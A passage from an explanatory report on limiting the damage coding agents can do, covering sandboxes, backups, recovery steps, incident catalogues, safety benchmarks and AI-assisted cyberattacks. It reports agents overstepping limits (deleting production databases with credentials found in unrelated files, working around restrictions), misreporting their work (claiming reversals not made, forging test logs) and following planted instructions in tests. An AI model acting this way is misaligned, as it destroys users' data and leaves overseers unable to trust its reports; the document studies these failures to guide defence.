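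The developer should also test the limits before relying on them. Jarmak recommends checking that forbidden actions fail, permitted ones work, and dangerous actions close to the permitted ones also fail. Here, the developer would try to push to the main branch and to contact an address that isn't on the list, confirm that both attempts fail, and then confirm that a push to the new branch succeeds. The test should be repeated after any change to a role, credential or tool.

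### Whether people keep the limits on

The practical objection to tight limits is that they get in the way, so people loosen them or turn them off. Builds and tests often need access that nobody expected. Anthropic lists Docker, a common tool for running containers, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox and suggests running it outside. In the open-source assistant OpenClaw, Eykholt and colleagues found permission rules spread over so many levels that users could easily misconfigure them or weaken the protection. Too little access can also make an agent's work worse, because the agent makes decisions without seeing the full state of the system.

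Defenders reply that a well-designed sandbox removes more interruptions than it causes, because the agent can work inside the boundary without asking for permission. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland at Cursor, reports that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

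Both figures come from vendors describing their own products, and they measure different things. Neither measures how much harm the sandbox prevented or how often it blocked useful work. But they partly address the objection, since users who dislike interruptions have a reason to leave the sandbox on. Fewer prompts should also reduce approval fatigue.

The sandbox's design affects how much friction remains. Cursor's agents at first kept repeating commands that the sandbox had blocked. Betts and colleagues changed the error messages to state which limit had blocked the command and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more access. The agents then recovered much better, although the article gives no figures. Even so, when the article appeared in February 2026, only a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox.

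A company can require Claude Code's built-in sandbox through centrally managed settings. However, it can't always get permissions narrow enough for the task, because some platforms issue a single credential that can both read and delete data. Jarmak suggests placing a service in front of the platform that accepts only specific operations, or moving the work to an environment where damage wouldn't matter. If neither is possible, a person has to approve each destructive call.

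## The case for making actions reversible

Some mistakes will get past both the person who approves an agent's actions and the limits around it. In July 2026, a coding agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command whose name suggests a harmless comparison, and emptied a production database. A busy reviewer could easily have approved it, and a rule that blocked the words "delete" and "drop" would not have stopped it. The loss then depends on how old the newest surviving copy is (the recovery point) and how long it takes to get that copy running (the recovery time).

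Making actions reversible is attractive mainly because nobody has to foresee the mistake. Last night's backup is equally useful whether an agent, an intruder or the developer destroyed the data. azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, describes running the same Prisma command by hand, with the same wrong address, and losing every table. A team can also test its backups in advance by restoring one and timing the process, but it can't find out beforehand whether a tired reviewer will catch the next bad command.

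### Four deletions and what survived them

Agents were destroying production data before the current models existed. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*).

The best-documented case since then happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it found that two credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains,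 but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. With one request to Railway, the company's hosting provider, the agent deleted the production database in nine seconds.

Reports conflict over which credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it found an AWS key. Crane and Abdelwahab, in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, say it was a Railway token. Both reproduce the request, which went to Railway's address, so the AWS version is almost certainly wrong. They disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says more limited tokens existed but the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

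Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared from view along with the database. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, renters were arriving to collect cars, but the restored system had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild them from card payments, calendars and emails.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Railway keeps separate copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, but customers had no reason to count on them. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour grace period applied only to deletions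 in the dashboard. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended it to API deletions (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026).

The Prisma command was run in the Supabase case of 28 July 2026. Prisma is a tool for changing a database's structure, and Supabase is the service that hosted the database. To work out what a change requires, older versions of Prisma replay the project's past changes in a disposable "shadow database", which they wipe at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma reset all 22 tables. It then began rebuilding them from an outdated list of changes, so the tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared entirely, as Antipov reports. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). It was a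 personal project, so the main harm was the extra work.

Madden's employer makes Prisma, and version 8 of Prisma no longer uses a shadow database, which prevents this particular mistake. Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent that has the production password from connecting directly and running any command.

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror of a project on a Windows computer. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The existing script couldn't update the mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 working files by the developer's count. It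 also damaged the project's Git history, and the developer had no current copy anywhere else. The agent reported the problem only after the script had finished.

These figures come from the developer alone, and the original Reddit post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Still, both the mechanism and the lack of a usable backup are plausible. In this case and at PocketOS, the nearest copy was stored inside what the agent deleted.

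### What each recovery tool restores

No single tool covers all four cases.

| Tool | What it brings back | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Git | Any committed version of the project's files | Uncommitted work, files that Git ignores, live databases |
| Agent checkpoint | Files as they were before the agent edited them | Databases, outside services, deployments |
| Volume backup | The whole database at the time of the snapshot | Later changes, and often deletion of the volume |
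| Point-in-time recovery | The database at a chosen moment | Anything from before someone turned it on |
| Copy stored elsewhere | The database at the time of the copy, on any host | Later changes |
| Staged release | The previous version of the program | Data that the new version changed |
| Feature flag | The old behaviour, within seconds | Data, and any feature without a switch |

Git, a version-control system, saves the state of a project each time someone commits a change. It keeps this history in a hidden folder inside the project, so a script that deletes the project can delete the history too. Pushing the history to a remote copy before the agent starts takes seconds and would have preserved whatever Git tracked among the 48,218 files.

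Agent checkpoints are more convenient but cover less. Claude Code's checkpoints record its file edits but not changes made by a cleanup script run from the shell, so they would not have restored those files. They also don't cover databases, so they would not work for PocketOS or the Supabase project.

For databases, point-in-time recovery loses the least data. A database such as Postgres writes each change to a log before applying it, and the host stores that log along with periodic full copies. To restore the database, the host loads a full copy and replays the log up to the chosen moment. If this had been running in the Supabase case, the developer could have restored the database to the minute before the command. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a version that reaches back about four weeks. It builds the restored database beside the damaged one, so the team can compare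 them and copy over only the rows it needs. Someone has to turn the feature on before it is needed, because the recovery window starts with the first full copy made afterwards.

Ordinary volume backups are simpler, but they can be lost. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. Restoring a backup removes every newer one, so a team that picks one that is too old may lose a better copy. Wiping the volume deletes all its backups.

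Railway therefore recommends a third layer, a nightly job that exports the database and uploads the file to separate storage, either in Railway or with another company. Using another company is safer because the token at PocketOS gave access to everything in the account, so storage in the same account could have been deleted too. Ideally, the backup job uses a key that can add files but can't delete or overwrite them, and the agent never has access to the account that owns the storage. At Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte a month, keeping two weeks of nightly 10-gigabyte copies would cost about $2.10 a month.

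Grace periods also help, within limits. Railway's 48-hour delay covers deleted volumes, but not a command that empties the tables inside a volume, as in the Supabase case. The delay can also run out before anyone notices the deletion. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at six on a Friday evening, the window closes on Sunday evening, before the office reopens.

Bad code needs a different kind of undo, such as a staged release, in which a new version goes to a small share of users first and spreads only if it works. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that the hosting company Vercel moves through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. It also reports that the payments company Stripe released new versions of its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of them. Some of those reversals may have been false alarms, but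 that is acceptable when reversing a release does little harm.

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. Developers have to build the flag beforehand, because adding one during an outage requires a release. A flag also can't restore deleted data. If the new version has deleted a column from the database, the old version will fail when someone switches back to it. paddo recommends adding the new column first and keeping both columns until nobody is likely to want the old one.

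Slow faults are a problem for all these tools. A fault that users notice only after three weeks will pass through every six-hour stage, and by then the daily backups contain it too.

### Actions with no undo

An email can't be unsent once it has arrived. The sender can only take a compensating step, a second action that repairs some of the harm, such as sending a correction. For a payment, the compensating step is a refund or a reversing transfer. paddo advises writing the code for these steps before anyone needs it. If an agent charges 3,000 customers twice, the team has little time to work out how to issue 3,000 refunds, and a refund script written in a hurry can introduce new errors.

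A new version of a mobile app is also hard to withdraw because copies are already on people's phones, so developers often ship risky features switched off. Cached copies of a web page can persist after someone has corrected the original.

Leaked secrets are worse because the damage may continue unnoticed. Deleting a password from a public repository doesn't remove it from copies that others have made. The owner has to revoke the password, issue a new one and search the logs for signs that someone used the old one. If an intruder used it to copy customer records, the owner can't make those records private again and can only warn the people affected and help them protect themselves.

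A delay can make some of these actions reversible. If a program holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, or sends payments only once a day, someone can cancel a bad batch before it goes out. Delays don't suit every action (a password-reset email has to arrive at once), and they help only if someone checks the queue. The earlier case for human approval is strongest where a delay isn't possible.

Restoring a database can also leave it inconsistent with records in other companies' systems. When Crane restored the three-month-old copy, newer customers were missing from PocketOS's database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected it to take weeks to reconcile the records.

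### One deletion, hour by hour

The loss of the DataTalks.Club course platform in February 2026 shows how recovery point and recovery time work in practice. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform alone, published the times in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud services to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the services it manages. Grigorev had left that file on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing services and began creating duplicates. While cleaning these up, the agent unpacked an archive from the old computer, which replaced the new state file with the original. It then proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes every service listed in the state file. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, saw the command but let it run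 because he thought it would delete only the duplicates.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February, 2 a.m. | AWS, the cloud host, makes its nightly snapshot |
| About 11 p.m. | The agent destroys the production services, and Grigorev soon finds the site down |
| Midnight | Grigorev pays for faster support, which adds about 10% to the bill |
| 27 February, 12:30 a.m. | AWS confirms that it still holds a snapshot |
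| About 10 p.m. | The database is back |

The deletion came 21 hours after the last nightly snapshot. If AWS restored that snapshot, students could have lost up to 21 hours of homework, though Grigorev describes everything as restored and gives no figure for that period. Recovery took about a day, even though the deletion was discovered within minutes. Most of that day was spent getting access to the snapshot. Deleting the database had also deleted its automatic backups, and Grigorev couldn't see the surviving copy and hadn't known it existed.

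Grigorev then set up a job that creates a new database from the 2 a.m. backup at about 3 a.m. each night. Creating it takes 20 to 30 minutes. The job runs a simple query to check that the database works, then stops the database to save money. If the same deletion happened at 11 p.m., the site could return as soon as Grigorev started the spare copy and redirected traffic to it, but students could still lose up to 21 hours of work. Reducing that loss would require more frequent backups or point-in-time recovery.

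The nightly check may miss an empty table, because Grigorev's example query only counts the rows and succeeds even if there are none. Before the job deletes the previous day's copy, it should compare the count with that day's and stop if the number has fallen sharply.

In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview, Grigorev argues that the best protection is to give the agent no route to production. But he kept development and production in one AWS account because separate accounts seemed like too much work for one person. Many small projects will make the same choice, and for them independent backups are a form of protection that takes less work. Those backups still have to survive the most destructive command the agent could run, so Grigorev now exports a copy each night to storage that Terraform doesn't manage.

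### What to do after a deletion

The order of the response matters, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence or the last good copy.

1. Stop the agent and everything it started. A script can keep running after the user closes the chat. Pause scheduled jobs as well, including backups, because tonight's job may replace the last good copy with a copy of an empty database. Yan's cases show that stopping an agent often leaves the system in an uncertain state, so nobody should assume that the damage ended there.

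2. Revoke every credential the agent could reach, including those it doesn't seem to have used. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel a token, and another process may still hold it. Use a separate login for the recovery.

3. Save the logs somewhere else. These include the agent's conversation, the output of its commands and the host's record of events. Grigorev's control panel showed no snapshots, but the AWS event log showed that the 2 a.m. backup had existed. If files are missing from a disk, stop using the disk, because new data can overwrite what a recovery program might still find.

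4. Establish what is actually missing. The agent's explanation is a poor guide. At PocketOS, the agent wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken, and Crane presents it as evidence of what went wrong. A model writes such text afterwards, in answer to a question, and it need not describe what led to the action. Compare the logs with the live system instead, and ask the host what it still holds. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both appeared to have lost their recent backups, and in both cases the host had a copy.

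5. Restore into a new place and leave the damaged system alone for the moment. A person should run these commands, or at least read each one. Abdelwahab warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. If customers start work on an old copy while the host searches for a newer one, keep both, because each will contain records that the other lacks.

6. Check the result before letting users back in. Railway suggests comparing the number of rows in each table and looking at recent records in the most important ones. Compare payments and bookings with outside services too. Restart the scheduled jobs last. A database restored to 2 a.m. has no record of the emails and invoices that went out at 9 a.m., and a job that starts too early may send them all again.

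## What incident records and benchmarks say about these controls

Dramatic cases such as the PocketOS deletion are poor guides to what usually goes wrong, because a mishap that wastes someone's afternoon rarely makes the news. To get a wider view, researchers have collected hundreds of complaints and incident reports and built test projects where agents can do damage without hurting anyone. This evidence shows a good deal about how agents fail, but less about how well each control works.

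### What users report

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws on 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public bug reports and complaints, from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. A vote among three language models narrowed these to 789 that appeared to describe a safety failure, and human reviewers confirmed 547. The reviewers rated 326 of the confirmed failures as high or critical, meaning that the harm was irreversible or took extensive manual work to repair. Data loss occurred in 170.

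An issue could carry several labels. The most common label, on 221 issues, was for breaking an explicit instruction. Agents also performed destructive operations such as deleting files (134 issues), got around access limits (100), and lost track of earlier instructions or the project's current state (89). In other cases, they claimed to have done work they had not (86), forged evidence such as test logs (53), or presented flawed or unchecked work as sound (50).

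One developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live service without modifying anything already there. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then said it had reversed the change when it hadn't. Another developer asked for cloud infrastructure to hold a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month, and the developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400.

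Al Hasan and Biswas also assigned causes. The most common, in 244 issues, was that the agent put the task ahead of the user's restrictions. In 141, it treated sensitive files like any others, and in 122 it took a shortcut that made an error disappear without fixing the fault. These causes are less reliable than the failure counts because the researchers inferred them from complaints, some of which quoted the agent's own account of its mistake. When they examined 15 cases more closely, they attributed nine to the model and six to the harness.

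### Why issue trackers can't give failure rates

More than 65% of the confirmed failures arose during bug fixing and setup or configuration. This doesn't show that these tasks are riskier than others, because they may make up a similar share of what people ask agents to do. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of sessions that went well, which an issue tracker doesn't record. Al Hasan and Biswas list this among their limitations, although elsewhere they conclude that the power to change a code base makes breakdowns more likely.

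Some failures are also more likely to reach a tracker than others, because users tend to report severe and visible damage and companies often handle incidents internally. Popular tools attract more reports, and reports go out of date as models change. The number of labels for losing track of instructions or project state fell from 22 in September 2025 to five in January 2026. Newer models may have improved, but users didn't consistently record which version they had.

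When a control works, there is usually nothing to report. This is the most serious bias for judging controls, and it also affected Yan's 30 episodes of lost control.

### Actual harm and demonstrated attacks

Public incident catalogues have similar gaps, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates actual harm from demonstrations. Its 487 records cover many kinds of AI agent. It marks a record as realized harm only if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. If a researcher shows that an attack works on a live product, the registry records that separately as a demonstrated capability.

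Only 184 records involved realized harm. These included 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker, but just five of the 285 records from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) found a similar split in its catalogue. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, but only two of 72 incidents that caused harm in the world. Sixty-two of those 72 incidents involved no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database (23), and taking a high-impact step that nobody had checked or limited (21).

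These counts justify more attention to ordinary mistakes, but they don't show that prompt injection is harmless. A victim may never learn why a secret leaked, and researchers' disclosures let vendors fix flaws before criminals use them. The registry also can't show which controls work, because the sources for 390 of its 487 records gave no information about whether a control worked. Kumar and colleagues' employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

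Vendors can find failures that never reach a public tracker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic responded by adding an enforced limit and suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations.

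### How agents behave in test projects

A benchmark can count successes as well as failures. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has 716 tasks set in small software projects, each containing a hazard. In 289 tasks, a file or tool output contains a malicious instruction. In 186, there is no attacker, but the agent can take a dangerous shortcut instead of using a safe method. In the other 241, something in the project, such as a README file, indicates that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

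SABER scores what the agent did and how the project changed. After each run, a program compares the agent's commands and tool calls with patterns known to be harmful for that task. It also checks for changes such as destroyed files or weakened access rules. A language model then looks for harm that the fixed rules missed. An agent that deletes a table fails even if it later recognises the danger.

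Hu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and eleven open models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi, MiniMax and Ling families. Opus 4.6 did best, with harmful violations in 54.7% of its runs, excluding those in which it achieved nothing useful or refused without good reason. Those runs with violations made up about 47% of all its runs. GPT-5.4 reached 63.9% and DeepSeek-R1 84.7%. On a sample of 100 tasks, the rate for Opus 4.6 was 51% in the original harness and 39% in each of two others.

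Across all models, 48% of harmful runs happened because the agent misunderstood what the task required or allowed. The agent followed a planted instruction in 25%, and in another 25% it carried out a harmful operation that the surroundings should have ruled out. In most of the rest, it gave the user harmful advice.

In one task, the user asks the agent to free space on a shared machine by clearing old files from a single project. The agent can use a tool that moves that project's files into quarantine or a quicker one that deletes the shared cache, including other projects' files. Opus 4.6 used the quarantine tool, and DeepSeek-R1 deleted the cache. Both ran in a container without network access, which protected the host computer but not the other projects' files. Limiting write access to the one project's folder would have prevented the damage.

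SABER's rates say little about an ordinary working day, because every task contains a hazard and no user is available to answer questions.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested coding agents on harmless requests with permission checks turned off. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted every file. Across 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 went beyond the request in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

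Qu and colleagues attribute most of this gap to OpenHands' practice of asking before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks overall. These results are limited evidence for approval, because the two harnesses may differ in other ways that matter and the figures for OpenHands leave out runs that timed out. The automatic scoring also raised false alarms. When a person rechecked a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of the flagged ones had stayed within bounds.

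A paired test by Qu and colleagues gives cleaner evidence about instructions. When they removed a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch, Sonnet 4.6's rate of overstepping in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8%, and GLM-4.6's rate in the same harness rose from 0% to 17.1%. The test used 76 hand-picked scenarios, and the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points in the broader set. Stating the limits of a task takes little effort and sometimes helps a lot, as Yang and colleagues also found with automated reviewers. A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overstepping in 19.5% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models, but its scenarios adapt to bring out this behaviour.

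### Rebuilding real incidents

Wang and colleagues' ROGUE-AI system tests whether the cause named in an incident report produces the harm. It rebuilds the incident offline in two versions that are meant to differ only in that cause. For the Replit deletion, the project's tests use the production database in one version and a temporary database in the other. If agents destroy production data only in the first version, the shared production database is a cause.

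The researchers made 108 such replications from 96 incidents, not all of which involved coding agents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard present, and in at most 1% without it. The paper's headline figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, is less informative about current models, because these five reproduced it in only 57 of the 108 in the main runs. The other 39 successes counted in the 89% came from older or weaker models, or from later versions of the replications that added turns or restored missing product details.

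Newer models caused harm less often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set. Agents in finished products also avoided most of the well-known incidents. Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 each ran ten replications of destructive actions with approval prompts off, and neither repeated the Replit or Terraform deletion.

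Both did repeat the failure every time in a case involving iCloud, Apple's online storage. The agent had to reorganise documents that were stored online, with only empty placeholders on the computer. It copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. A person could easily approve those commands, and a sandbox would have to allow access to the folder for the agent to do the task. An independent backup is the most dependable protection here, provided it contains the documents themselves.

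ROGUE-AI also tested defences taken from the incident reports and vendors' fixes. These are the totals for the five models:

| Defence | Sessions with harm | With harm after changes meant to evade the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or warning labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Limits on tools, such as allowlists, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
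| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

The rows don't rank the defences fairly, because the researchers tested them on different incidents. Confirmation scored perfectly because the simulated user approved only actions the task had asked for. Anthropic's human testers were far less reliable. Confirmation also hindered the work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with it, and 94 of 234 (40%) with no defence.

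Limits on tools failed mostly when they checked how an action looked instead of what it could do. In one replication, an outside tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it was tied to a fingerprint of the tool's full description and the system checked that fingerprint at every call.

Written rules did poorly. On the replications each model failed most often, harm rates remained at 67% to 80% even when the user's message repeated the relevant rule. A warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence worked better, cutting harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Sonnet 4.6, though other models still caused harm in as many as 62% of sessions. Someone has to know about a hazard to write such a warning, and by then removing the hazard may be simpler.

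### Which control fits which failure

The main failure types in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection need different controls. The table below matches failures to controls based on how the controls work, because none of these studies compared the controls on the same incidents. The numbers are label counts, so some issues appear in more than one row.

| Failure | Could prevent it | Only limits the loss | Does nothing |
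|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction (221) | Read-only access to protected files, or a person who reads the changes | Git history | A network allowlist, if the change is local |
| Destructive operation (134) | Access that excludes the target, or an approval prompt that identifies it | A backup stored elsewhere | A sandbox with the target inside it |
| Getting around access limits (100) | Limits that the operating system or outside service enforces | Credentials that expire | Backups, if the agent only reads data |
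| Losing track of instructions or project state (89) | Permission settings outside the conversation, or a fresh check of the project | Git history and checkpoints | An instruction that has dropped out of the conversation |
| False report of success (189) | Tests that someone other than the agent runs | A staged release | A sandbox |
| Leaked secret (44) | Keeping the secret out of the agent's reach | Revoking the secret | Backups |

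Enforced limits are least effective against part of the most common failure. An operating system can make a configuration file read-only, but it can't enforce an instruction like "keep the existing architecture" or check whether a change to a permitted file is the one the user wanted. A person has to read the changed lines to check these things. This is still a form of approval, but it happens after the work is finished and requires fewer decisions than approving every command.

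A network allowlist does not fully protect secrets. If the model is hosted, the allowlist has to permit connections to the model's vendor, and the harness sends the vendor what the agent reads. In one reported case, an agent investigating a login error searched the developer's computer for credentials and used the production secrets it found. Keeping those secrets off the machine would have prevented this, regardless of which addresses the agent could contact.

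Undoing changes can fix many kinds of mistakes, but not all the damage they cause. Of the 547 issues, 411 involved a system that stopped working properly, and restoring an earlier version would probably have helped with many of them. Backups could have limited the loss in many of the 170 cases of lost data. They would not have undone the exposure in the 101 security breaches or recovered the money in the 48 cases of financial loss, where a spending cap would have been more useful.

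For a small project, this makes independent backups and the removal of production credentials better first steps than more permission prompts.

### Data that would settle the question

Vendors already have much of the missing information. They could use their logs to report how many sessions of each kind took place, which controls were active, and how many actions those controls blocked. If they published only the failures, their data would have the same main fault as the issue trackers, which leave out these figures.

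Users choose their own controls, so even complete logs would have the same weakness as Anthropic's comparison of approval modes. A vendor could avoid this by randomly assigning controls to users who agree to take part, then comparing serious harm per session. If serious harm occurred once in 10,000 sessions, each group would need about 470,000 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting a control that halved that rate. Few organisations other than the vendors could run a trial that large.

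A smaller experiment could use ROGUE-AI's paired replications, with real people approving actions in one group, enforced limits in another, and backups in a third. It would have to continue after the damage, while someone tried to restore the system. SABER, ROGUE-AI and the overeager-agent study all count a deletion as harm whether or not anyone could undo it, so they can't show how much a backup helps. Researchers could compare all three controls by measuring the hours of work lost, the time to recover and the number of tasks finished.

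## Securing deployed software against attackers who use AI

An attacker can harm a coding agent's user by breaking into software the agent helped build, without attacking the agent itself. Since autumn 2026, criminals and state-backed groups have increasingly used their own AI agents to do this. A small team with a few days for security work has to decide what to do first. It could have the strongest available model search its code for flaws before an attacker's model does. Or it could start with problems that are easy to find, such as outdated packages, forgotten servers and old passwords, and make sure it can fix flaws as fast as it learns of them.

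### How the attacks work

Most of the recent warnings concern agentic offensive frameworks, which connect a language model to programs that map networks, try passwords and exploit flaws. ARTEX, the best known, began as a tool for penetration testing. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes a campaign that Italy's cybersecurity agency observed. One agent assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while five others gathered information, mapped targets, found vulnerabilities, broke in and kept their access. They compromised large numbers of systems within hours and used breached machines to reach others that weren't directly connected to the internet.

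Attackers who use AI mostly exploit old weaknesses. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency found that none of the weaknesses involved were new and thought that good basic practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But agents search more thoroughly than people do. They can find a forgotten key or an unprotected API within minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

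The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes attackers who quickly combine several minor misconfigurations to take control of a system. "Super intelligence" is the US government's term for AI under an executive order (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The FBI named no victims or culprits.

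Neither agency gave a count. Investigators may also be seeing mainly careless attackers, because today's frameworks are easy to detect. Some ARTEX traffic, for example, contains the word "artex".

Companies in Japan must report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold within weeks. AI's contribution to this rise is uncertain, because Nippon.com reports only that many of the breaches are thought to involve it, and one break-in at a cloud provider can lead several of its customers to file reports.

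### The case for searching your own code first

Skilled attackers used to be scarce and went after valuable targets, so small companies faced only automated scans for well-known flaws. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that agents have ended this protection, as Zorz (2026) reports in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*. Computing time is cheap enough for an agent to search a small firm's custom programs, old APIs and commit history. No outside vendor will patch the firm's own programs, and if the firm doesn't look for flaws in them, an intruder may find them first.

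Models have also become very good at this search. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models have now solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking range (a practice network to break into), which had no flaws planted for them to find.

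Coding agents can write insecure code, which is another reason to search for vulnerabilities. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent SWE-agent produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. The researchers chose requests that had led human programmers to write vulnerable code, so agents should produce vulnerabilities less often in ordinary work, and the model is now old. Still, a team that tested only whether each feature worked would have accepted most of the insecure code.

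A team may also have only limited time with the best model, as users of Fable 5 found in June.

### The case for fixing first

For many projects, finding flaws is no longer the slow part. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of what it reports to them. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, has followed the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

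| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In about two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes.

The 217 fixes are more fairly compared with the flaws that Anthropic has reported but not marked fixed than with all 37,966 findings. The larger number overstates the problem, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, puts the reported but unfixed flaws at 4,866, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) counts 5,087. By either count, about 4% of the reported flaws have a recorded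 fix. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic didn't update the ledger from late May until about the start of September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own software without any entry in the ledger.

Someone also has to check whether each finding is real. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates, and it names human validation as the bottleneck. Outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the candidates they had examined by November. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service were not vulnerabilities. A high confirmation rate among reviewed candidates doesn't guarantee that the rest will be confirmed at the same rate, or that a project's maintainers will agree with the reviewers.

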